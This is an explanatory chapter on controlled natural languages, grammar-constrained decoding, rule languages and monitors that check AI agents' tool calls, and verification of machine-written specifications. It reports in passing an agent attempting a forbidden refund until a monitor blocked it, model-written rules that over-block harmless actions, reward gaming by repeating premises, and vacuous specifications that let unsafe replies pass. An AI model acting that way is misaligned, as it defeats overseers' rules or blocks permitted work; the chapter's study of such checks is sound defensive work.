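ACE has a reasoner, RACE, that can determine whether a text contradicts itself, whether one text follows from another, and how a text answers a question. It gives its justifications in ACE, so users don't have to read formal logic. *Reasoning in ACE* (Fuchs and Kaljurand, 2006) calls a text consistent if no contradiction follows from it.

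Suppose a bank's specification consists of two sentences, "Every customer inserts a card with a code" and "John is a customer". Four further sentences show what the reasoner can find:

- "John inserts a card" follows, so adding it would be redundant.
- "John does not insert a card" contradicts the text.
- "John is tired" neither follows nor conflicts, so it would be new information.
- "John inserts a card that has a code" doesn't follow either, because the text connects the code to the inserting.

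The last result would surprise an author who meant that the card has a code, and might lead them to discover the mistake, but only if they thought to ask the question. No program can determine from the text alone which reading the author intended, since both are consistent and both imply that John inserts something and that there is a code.

ACE's designers try to reduce this risk by having the parser paraphrase its input. For "A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code", the paraphrase states that the customer has the code. An author who means that the card has the code must write "that is valid and that has a code", but most people would write the shorter version. The paraphrase shows the specification gap, but somebody still has to read it carefully enough to notice.

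### Precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity

Kuhn rates languages from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- **Precision** is how far the meaning of a text depends on its wording alone, without context.
- **Expressiveness** is the range of things the language can state. A language at level 1 lacks general statements about all individuals, or relations between two things, or both. First-order logic is at level 3.
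- **Naturalness** is how close the language is to ordinary English. At level 4 each sentence is good English, but longer texts are clumsy and repetitive.
- **Simplicity** depends on how many pages an exact description of the language would take. Level 5 means a single page, and levels 1 and 2 mean that nobody can write such a description.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
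|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SLANG (Ford's assembly instructions) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| ACE | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E2V (a research language) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Syllogisms ("Every A is a B") | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| COBOL (a programming language) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

COBOL borrows English words, but Kuhn doesn't count it as a controlled language because its statements don't follow English grammar. ACE doesn't reach the top level of precision because some conclusions, such as those about plurals, depend on extra axioms that the language doesn't specify.

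Among the 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be simpler (a correlation of 0.90) and less expressive (−0.66). Kuhn thinks a language with the top score on all four scales is practically impossible. Formalized-English, a language for representing knowledge, combines full precision with unusually high expressiveness, but it uses unnatural phrases such as "bird with chrc a good health". Kuhn means the scales to describe languages rather than rank them, since a language for assembly instructions doesn't need to express everything.

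### How grammar makes reasoning harder

Even a perfectly precise language may be too hard for a computer to reason in. *More Fragments of Language* (Pratt-Hartmann and Third, 2006) studies fragments of English, each limited to certain grammatical constructions. For each fragment, it examines how hard it is to decide whether a given set of sentences describes a logically possible situation. RACE performs this consistency check.

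The results in *More fragments of language* can be ordered by computational complexity. Some of the example sentences below come from *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which uses similar fragments to test language models.

| Grammar | Example | Difficulty of checking consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Every artist is a beekeeper. | Polynomial time |
| Syllogisms and verbs with objects | Every carpenter admires some writer. | Polynomial time |
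| Syllogisms and relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | NP-complete |
| Relative clauses and verbs with one object | Every artist who employs a carpenter admires some writer. | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with pronouns that refer to the closest allowed noun | Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him. | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with pronouns that can refer to other nouns | The same sentence, where "him" may be the carpenter | Undecidable |

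Adding relative clauses to syllogisms makes it harder to check whether a text is consistent, because the sentences can then express 3-SAT, the problem used earlier to show that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. "Every artist is a beekeeper" requires each person to be a non-artist or a beekeeper. This is a clause with two options, and a program can quickly check any number of such clauses by following chains of implications. "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" produces a clause with three options, since each person must be a non-artist, a musician or a writer. If the text also states that some artist exists, the program has to determine whether one person could satisfy every clause at once, which is 3-SAT.

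*Semantic Complexity*, a later chapter by Pratt-Hartmann, shows that adding verbs with one object to syllogisms doesn't increase the computational complexity of reasoning, and that adding verbs with two objects, such as "give", increases it only modestly. But combining verbs with relative clauses makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so the hardest cases provably take exponential time. The NEXPTIME-complete problems at the next level are at least as hard.

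Pronouns are the last step. The language E2V contains the sentence about the artist, the carpenter and the beekeeper, and takes "him" to be the artist:

$$\forall x\,\Big(\mathrm{artist}(x) \wedge \exists y\,(\mathrm{carpenter}(y) \wedge \mathrm{employs}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \forall y\,(\mathrm{beekeeper}(y) \wedge \mathrm{admires}(y,x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{despises}(x,y))\Big)$$

This formula needs only two variables, because y can be reused for the beekeeper after the part stating that the artist employs a carpenter. If "him" were the carpenter, the formula would need a separate variable for each of the three people. An algorithm can decide whether any set of two-variable formulas is consistent, but no algorithm can do so for three-variable formulas. Adding verbs with two objects to a grammar like E2V's also makes consistency undecidable.

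"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every text. ACE allows all these constructions, so no sound reasoner for the whole of ACE can reach an answer on every text. A sound reasoner could eventually find every contradiction, but it would search forever on some consistent texts. These results concern the worst case, and a short specification may cause no trouble, but they give designers a reason to leave out constructions that their users don't need.

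### Railway regulations

Norwegian railway engineers draw plans of tracks and signals in a design program, and the plans have to follow detailed regulations. Researchers had built a tool that checks the plans automatically using rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language, but the engineers in a pilot project could not understand the rules. Luteberget, Camilleri and colleagues therefore designed a controlled form of Norwegian that a program translates into Datalog (*Participatory Verification of Railway Infrastructure by Representing Regulations in RailCNL*, 2017).

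One rule, in English translation, is "A signal must have height 4.0m or 4.5m." With clearer names than the program uses, it becomes

```
allowed(S)   :- signal(S), height(S, 4.0).
allowed(S)   :- signal(S), height(S, 4.5).
violation(S) :- signal(S), !allowed(S).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and "!" means "not". The first two lines define a signal of permitted height, and the third reports every signal that doesn't meet this definition. When the tool finds a violation, it highlights the object in the drawing and shows the RailCNL sentence beside the original regulation, so an engineer can check whether the two agree.

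The paper's example shows why someone should check the RailCNL version against the original regulation. The regulation forbids detection sections, the stretches of track on which equipment detects trains, to be shorter than 21 metres. The RailCNL version requires two axle counters to be more than 21.0 metres apart, and the Datalog rule reports distances below 21.0. A section of exactly 21 metres satisfies the regulation and passes the Datalog check, but it violates the RailCNL sentence that is supposed to connect the two. The RailCNL version also relies on an engineer's knowledge that axle counters mark the ends of a section.

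Luteberget and colleagues surveyed 938 phrases from four chapters of the regulations. They judged 602 to be requirements and 391 to be relevant to this kind of check, and RailCNL could express 291 of those (74%). Coverage ranged from 95% for general track planning to 60% for train detectors. The 291 are a little under half of all the requirements in these chapters, which is a good result for a tool that checks drawings, because many of the rest concern matters that a drawing doesn't show. The researchers also wanted to mark vague requirements in RailCNL so that a person would check them.

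### Flight software and tax law

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does a similar job for requirements about time. Its users fill in a fixed pattern of condition, component, timing and response, as in "When low_fuel the monitor shall within 5 seconds satisfy warning". FRET translates this into temporal logic, which adds symbols for "always" (□) and "at some point" (◇) to ordinary logic:

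$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{becomes}(\mathrm{low\_fuel}) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\,\mathrm{warning}\big)$$

The word "when" refers to the moment the fuel becomes low. A monitor that flashed one brief warning would meet the requirement, even if the fuel stayed low for an hour. If the timing is left out, FRET defaults to "eventually", which allows the warning to come after the engine has stopped. FRET shows what each requirement means in words and diagrams and lets users simulate it, so that they can catch meanings they didn't intend.

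FRET can also detect requirements that no component could always meet. Suppose a pump must switch off immediately when the fuel is low and switch on immediately when the aircraft begins to land. A consistency check would find no problem, because the two events may never coincide. But the pump can't control when they happen, and if both happen at once, it can't meet both requirements. In 2020 NASA researchers and colleagues used FRET to formalise requirements for ten control problems from Lockheed Martin, then checked models of the systems against them.

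Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala in 2021. It is a programming language for laws that describe a calculation, and it is related to controlled natural languages but is not one. A programmer and a lawyer go through a statute together and write code beneath each passage.

Statutes often state a general rule and give the exceptions elsewhere, and Catala programs can have the same structure. For example, US tax law lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. In Catala, the programmer writes the later paragraph as an exception to the first, without editing the code for the first. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. This is the kind of default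 reasoning McCarthy wanted, but a person has to state which rule overrides which.

Catala's designers proved the central steps of its compiler correct. They also found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits when they wrote the rules in Catala. The compiler proof doesn't show that the code under a passage of law matches the passage's meaning, so a lawyer has to help check that.

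### Reading and writing

Kuhn reviews studies of whether controlled languages work. Two studies of the forerunner of Simplified Technical English found that it significantly improved comprehension, especially for complex texts and non-native speakers. Other studies found similar effects, but these were not statistically significant. Companies that used controlled English with machine translation reported large savings. One reported that it translated five times faster, and another that it corrected the output three or four times faster.

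In an experiment by Kuhn, who has worked on ACE, people found this language, which translates into logic, easier and faster to understand than a common notation for formal knowledge. Tests of Rabbit, a similar language, gave mixed results. Being easier to understand than a formal notation is also a low standard, and understanding most sentences isn't enough for a specification. The dangerous sentences look like ordinary English but mean something else, as the one about the valid card does.

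Controlled languages are harder to write than to read. Luteberget and colleagues warn that writing in a formal one can be as difficult as programming, because the writer has to keep to a grammar that looks like English but excludes most of it. They had not yet tested RailCNL's usability, but they proposed an editor that guides users towards permitted sentences. Drafter, an earlier system, did not let users type at all. Users started with "Schedule this event by applying this method" and replaced each vague phrase with one of the options offered, so every sentence they could produce was valid.

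Language models can also help people write in a controlled language. In 2025 Zhenchang Xing and colleagues introduced CNL-P, a controlled language for writing instructions to language models. A converter based on a language model rewrites ordinary English in CNL-P, and a separate program checks the result for errors. This arrangement would also suit ACE or FRET. A language model would draft a sentence and revise it until the parser accepted its grammar.

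The parser can't catch a valid sentence that doesn't mean what its author intended. A language model trained on ordinary English, where "a card with a code" is a card that has a code, could easily write "Every customer inserts a card with a code" for an author who means that. ACE would accept the sentence but take "with a code" to modify "inserts" instead of "card". An author who had struggled with the grammar might know this rule, but one who has only approved a fluent draft probably won't, and depends entirely on the paraphrase to catch the mistake.

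## Restricting an AI system to a language that can be checked

Controlled languages restrict what people write. Engineers can similarly restrict an AI system so that it expresses its commands, actions or reasoning steps in a language that a program can check.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

Suppose a language model operates the doors of a house, and the door controller accepts only these commands:

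```
command = "open" door | "close" door | "wait" number "minutes"
door    = "front door" | "garage door"
```

If someone asks the model to shut the front door, it might reply "Sure, I'll close it", which the controller can't process. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. Before the model's software picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a complete command. It sets the probability of every other token to 0 and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

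| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Sure" 0.60, "close" 0.30, "open" 0.06, "wait" 0.04 | "close" 0.75, "open" 0.15, "wait" 0.10 |
| close | "the" 0.50, "front" 0.40, "garage" 0.10 | "front" 0.80, "garage" 0.20 |
| close front | "door" 0.90, others 0.10 | "door" 1 |
| close front door | end of reply 0.70, "now" 0.30 | end of reply 1 |

After "close", the program would also allow the token "gar", because "garage" begins with it, but not "gat".

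Every finished reply is therefore a valid command, however badly the model was trained, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose someone asks how cold it is outside, and the model would normally answer "close to freezing". The program allows "close" but removes "to", so the reply becomes a command to close a door the user never mentioned, and the house carries it out. Adding a command for doing nothing would help, but the model would still have to choose it.

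### Effects on reasoning

In 2024 Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that language models reasoned worse when they had to use a fixed format such as JSON, a common data notation. Some later researchers blamed the masking of tokens that would break the format, while others blamed the prompts or argued that the comparison had been unfair.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and expected format the same and varied only the masking. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer, either with no mask or with one that allowed exactly four letters. All six models in this comparison scored higher with the mask, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from the mask already containing the length of the answer.

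The paper also proves that masking can't make a correct answer less probable if the grammar allows that answer. Let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(\text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer})}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(\text{answer})$$

because no Z_t is greater than 1. In the example of the doors, "close front door" goes from a probability of about 0.08 to 0.60. Wrong commands become more probable too, and the chance of a command that starts with "open" rises from 6% to 15%. A benchmark counts an unreadable reply and a wrong answer as equally bad, but an unreadable reply leaves the doors as they were.

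The proof takes the model's reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover masks on the reasoning, where Tam and colleagues had found the harm. The largest of the six models scored 77.0% when it reasoned inside JSON, and 89.9% when it reasoned freely and the mask covered only the extracted answer, although two of the six did better with JSON, one of them by 6 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompts. The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary language and mask only the answer, which works whether the masks or the prompts cause the gap. Formatting the answer in a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens, while switching on the mask when the model finishes reasoning adds fewer than 15.

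### Rules for agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a program that sends money or edits a database. A grammar can ensure that a request to transfer $100 has an amount and a recipient, but not that the transfer should go ahead. Rule languages for agents add written conditions, which a program checks before the action runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this example:

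```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies whenever the agent is about to make a transfer. If the recipient is not a family member, the agent pauses until the user approves. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or have the language model reconsider.

The language can be this small because each condition is the name of a separate Python function that returns true or false. "is_to_family_member" means whatever its programmer made it mean, which is McDermott's point about names. Another rule stops a robot from pouring water on a laptop, and its function checks a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants.

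Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** The agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program for 422 of them. In 58 of those cases, the program didn't contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 (91%).
- **Household robot.** Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the tasks in each of ten hazardous categories. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.
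- **Driving.** The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

The checks took a few milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. These results show that the language can express many known risks. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen ones, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less effective, catching only 71% of the robot's hazardous tasks. One of them banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

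*AutoSpec* (2026) revises such rules automatically whenever people label an action as wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked. Bobrow and Stefik recommended much the same cycle of running and correcting expert systems.

### Rules about the order of actions

Many rules concern a sequence of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Agent-C, a language with words such as "Before" and "After". A shop can use it to require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. Agent-C translates the rule and the record of the agent's actions into logic. As the model writes its next request to a tool, an SMT solver checks whether the request would break a rule. If so, the software discards the request and has the model write another.

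In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid for by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund against its instructions, but Agent-C blocked it. Across the open models in the study, agents followed the rules 38% of the time with no guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The refund rule also has a small specification gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card", so this condition alone doesn't establish that the gift card exists.

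A rule that blocks actions one at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, therefore verify a whole plan before the agent does anything. One airline policy is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. As a formula, this is

$$\forall c \in \mathrm{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \mathrm{CheckUnflown}: \;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\mathrm{id} = c.\mathrm{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\mathrm{result} = \mathrm{true}$$

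Every cancellation c needs an earlier check c′ on the same reservation, and that check must have confirmed that no flight was taken.

Suppose the model proposes the following plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, decline.

The Dafny verifier examines every path through the plan. The path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flights already taken, so Dafny rejects the plan and the model has to repair it. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries. A monitor also checks each action during execution, because the model may depart from the plan.

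The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on airline bookings, shop orders and Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| | Airline: success / no violation | Shop: success / no violation | Toolathlon: success / no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 52% / 82% | 46% / 88% | 12% / 56% |
| AgentSpec | 56% / 86% | 38% / 89% | 9% / 47% |
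| Soteria | 88% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 19% / 100% |

The 100% figures follow almost automatically from the design, since the monitor blocks any action that would break one of the formulas, and the researchers counted violations of the same formulas. The success rates are more informative. On the airline and shop tasks, a verified plan seems to help the agent find a permitted way to finish. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent completed 30% of tasks if those with violations count, so following the rules meant completing fewer tasks. An airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard.

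A language model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues checked them against the policies. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced only 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they audited the results, they still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones.

Checking these rules is far easier than checking whether a text in Attempto is consistent, which no program can always decide. *VIGIL* (2026) explains that a rule about a finite record of actions expands into a formula with no "for all" or "there exists". If the record contains two cancellations and three checks, the solver has six pairs to compare.

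A monitor that blocks actions cannot by itself enforce a rule that requires a later action. For example, Toolathlon has a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. No monitor can determine at the moment of writing whether the agent will read the file back, but a verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

### Reasoning in steps that a solver can check

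A language model often writes out its reasoning before answering, and the answer can be right even if a step is wrong. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into logic, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the step follows from earlier steps and stated premises.

Their example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualified for a benefit in 2023. One step of the reasoning is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". It doesn't follow from the birth year alone, because the solver has no information about what an age is. The language model therefore supplies a premise from common sense:

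$$\forall x, y:\; \mathrm{age}(x, y) \le y - \mathrm{birthYear}(x)$$

The solver then looks for a case in which the premise is true, Charlie's birth year is 2005 and his age in 2023 is more than 18. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, no such case exists, so the step is valid.

The step "Charlie is at most 15" would fail the check because the premise doesn't support it. Feng and colleagues describe the step as a contradiction, but the premise only limits Charlie's age to 18, so it leaves open whether he is over 15.

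With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every step passed in only 45% of answers to logic puzzles, 25% of answers to biomedical questions and 15% of answers about tax law. Answers that passed were correct more often. On the logic puzzles, 94% of them were correct, compared with 76% of all answers, but on the biomedical questions the figures were 84% and 81%.

Passing the solver's check shows only that the translated steps follow from the premises, and a language model supplies both the translation and the premises. If the model supplied the premise that the sky is purple, the solver would accept any step that followed from it. A second language model therefore judges whether each premise is reasonable, which is useful but doesn't prove that the premises are true.

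*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the check while the model is still reasoning. When a step fails, the model rewrites it before continuing. Averaged over eight benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 78%, and the share of answers that were correct with every step verified rose from 22% to 47%. Models that already reasoned well gained less accuracy. On one set of logic puzzles, GPT-5-nano scored 100% without the checks and 99.5% with them. On another benchmark, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed verification dropped from 76% to 28%, while its accuracy went from 79% to 78%. For capable models, the main benefit may be that people can check their reasoning.

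Researchers also use solvers in training. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write their own solver scripts and use the results as evidence for their answers. A model rewarded for every valid step could earn rewards by repeating its premises, so *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) distinguishes steps that make progress from redundant ones.

### McIlraith's case for formal languages

Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects people to communicate with computers mostly in natural language. In a short talk, *Using Formal Languages* (McIlraith, 2024), she argues that formal languages should remain available alongside it for safety-critical systems and other cases that need precision. Formal languages have fixed meanings and established methods for drawing sound conclusions, verifying programs and building systems that are correct by design.

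Her examples are instructions for a household robot. "Do not vacuum while someone in the house is sleeping" is easy to write in temporal logic:

$$\Box\,(\mathrm{sleeping} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{vacuuming})$$

Another instruction is to help a passenger from a car to the sidewalk. The robot must open the nearest door, help the person stand, move them clear of the door, close it and walk them to the sidewalk. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from numerical rewards, and if each of these five steps earned one point, a robot that left the person standing in the road would get four points out of five.

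McIlraith recommends a reward machine, which is a diagram of stages with events that lead from one to the next. It can keep track of the five steps and give a reward only when the last is complete. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common form for rewards specified in various formal languages. A reward machine makes clear what the robot is rewarded for but can't guarantee that the robot learns to do it. The robot also needs a sensor to detect when "sleeping" is true, and the logic doesn't cover the sensor's reliability.

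### What a small language leaves out

A restricted language is checkable because it omits much of what people use language for. Designers of rule languages run into this limit. *MetaAct* (2026) has a language model fill in rules from a fixed menu of types, so it can't constrain failures the menu doesn't cover. *Sapien* (2026) builds its policies from regular expressions, a simple notation for patterns, but leaves some conditions in ordinary English for a language model to judge. *MENTOR* (2026) checks an agent's actions against temporal logic, but a language model must first label the user's request and some of the tools' outputs. When a language model supplies the label, a checker can show that the rule was applied to it correctly, but not that the label was right.

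Soteria avoids this problem by formalising only rules that it can enforce from the agent's tool calls. An airline agent could follow all 24 formulas and still misstate the refund policy to a customer, because no formula covers what it tells customers.

Defenders of small languages can reply that such languages are enough for many high-stakes tasks. When a customer talks to an airline's AI agent, the expensive or irreversible steps are cancellations and refunds, and each is a tool call with a few arguments. The agent can discuss the trip in unrestricted English as long as a program checks those calls.

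Companies already sell such checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks every request an agent makes to its tools against rules written in Cedar, a small language for permissions. The service blocks all requests by default, so a company has to list what its agents may do. AWS argues that the approach works at scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

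The reply holds for tools whose arguments are values such as amounts, dates and reservation numbers. It is weaker for a tool that runs any Python program, and AgentSpec missed more risks there than with the household robot. It fails for a tool that sends email if the danger is in the message. A rule can restrict who receives the email and how many the agent sends, but the body is still ordinary language.

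## Translating ordinary language into formal specifications

Formal proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI systems now write them quickly. In 2024 mathematicians began a multi-year effort to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude then produced a complete proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean can check every line, but a person still has to check the statement of the theorem. When the theorem is about software or an AI system, that statement usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language.

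### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs about software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing. Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash.

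The researchers didn't have to write specifications from nothing, because a fuzz test already implies one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they restated what each test expects as a property of the compiled program:

$$\forall x:\;\; \mathrm{size}(x) < 64\,\mathrm{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program exits normally on input } x$$

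Claude proved that the code would not crash, make a memory error or fail an assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code) for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report from OpenNET, puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

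The property doesn't require the output to be right, so an image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. It covers only the code that the 239 entry points reach, running on a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and one thread. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about one complete Linux program on x86, the usual processor type for laptops and servers.

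Google DeepMind attempted a more demanding specification in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One of them is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. Lean checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, which people have to trust.

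They also have to trust whatever lies outside the proof. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents built and proved correct. The proof didn't cover the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run, and a bug later turned up there.

Working on compiled code also avoids the risk that a formal description doesn't match the program. If an AI system describes a program in a formal language, any proof is only about the description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called SysMoBench. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps several copies of its data in agreement using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.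 Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

### The sorting function that returns nothing

With proofs this cheap, the weak point is the specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, take the request "sort a list". An AI system might formalise it as a condition on the output list b:

$$\forall i < j:\;\; b_i \le b_j$$

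A correct sorting function satisfies this. So does a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier would pass either one. The specification gap here is a missing condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input list a, each the same number of times:

$$\forall v:\;\; \mathrm{count}(v, b) = \mathrm{count}(v, a)$$

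The two conditions together define sorting for a list of numbers, but they may not be enough for a shop that sorts its orders by price. If two orders cost the same, the shop may want the older one to come first, and the conditions allow either arrangement. Even a perfect translation of the request "sort a list" would leave this open, because the request doesn't specify how to handle ties.

### What it takes to test a translation

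Autoformalisation is machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. The grammar of a translation is easy to test, because Lean rejects text that breaks its rules. A statement that passes is said to compile, but it can still be a bad translation. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

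They also describe how one translator, Kimina, handled a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina produced

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none is 5, so the condition is never true. Anything follows from a condition that is never true, so Lean will accept a proof of this theorem. The translation has turned a false claim about real numbers into a true but useless one about natural numbers. Every specially trained translator tested made similar silent corrections, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

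One way to test whether a machine-written specification is faithful is to prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by an expert. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, ran Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark that scores specifications this way. They judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, while 81.3% also passed CLEVER's own test. The measured success rate therefore depends a good deal on how validity is judged. The method also doesn't help outside a benchmark, since a developer who already had a correct reference specification wouldn't need the machine's.

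### claimcheck

When there is no reference, Amster and colleagues' tool claimcheck uses two language models to check whether a formal text matches the request. The first receives only the formal text and explains it in plain English. The second receives only that explanation and the original request, and judges whether they guarantee the same thing. Amster and colleagues think that showing both texts to a single model would bias it, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to interpret the formal text as a specification of sorting.

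In one example, the request is for a function that removes the front element of an array and returns the rest. The Dafny specification contains the condition

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

which looks right at a glance. The first model explains that the output c contains every element of a except the last. The second compares this with the request, which was to remove the first element, and rejects the specification.

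One benchmark contains 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a formal text in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. The wrong pairs are made by damaging correct ones, for instance by changing a number or replacing "for all" with "there exists". A judge could score well on such a benchmark just by noticing that a text had been edited, so about a third of the pairs contain edits that preserve the meaning, such as a double negation.

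The table gives the average of the percentage of faithful specifications a method accepts and the percentage of wrong ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

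On Dafny, claimcheck missed 5.5% of the wrong specifications and rejected about 8% of the faithful ones. If a company ran it on 1,000 specifications, 50 of them wrong, it would catch about 47 and miss 3 at these rates. It would also reject about 79 faithful specifications, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Even so, a person would have to check only about 126 specifications instead of 1,000.

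On Lean, claimcheck had a higher average score mainly because it accepted more of the faithful statements. However, it missed about 12% of the wrong ones, while the single model with the list missed about 4%. A missed error is usually worse than a false alarm in a safety check, so the single model with the list might be the better choice there despite its lower average. The advantage of separating the two steps also shrank as the judging model got stronger and disappeared for the strongest judge, at least in tests where the judge could also see the formal text.

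Real errors may be harder to spot than the ones in this benchmark. The Dafny specifications, for example, have no helper definitions, but in practice a specification may contain the condition "not Harmful(reply)" and define "Harmful" elsewhere. A model that saw only the condition would explain it as "the reply is not harmful". A judge would agree that this matches the request however "Harmful" was defined, so a reviewer has to read the definitions too.

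*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates this failure from two simpler ones. A proof can fail outright. It can also succeed without proving any condition that mentions the agreed specification, and a program can detect this by searching the text for the specification's terms. But a search can't detect a term with an empty definition, such as

```
predicate P(x: int) { true }
```

which is true of every number. If "Safe" had this definition, a verifier would prove that every reply is safe.

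### Specifications written with the code in view

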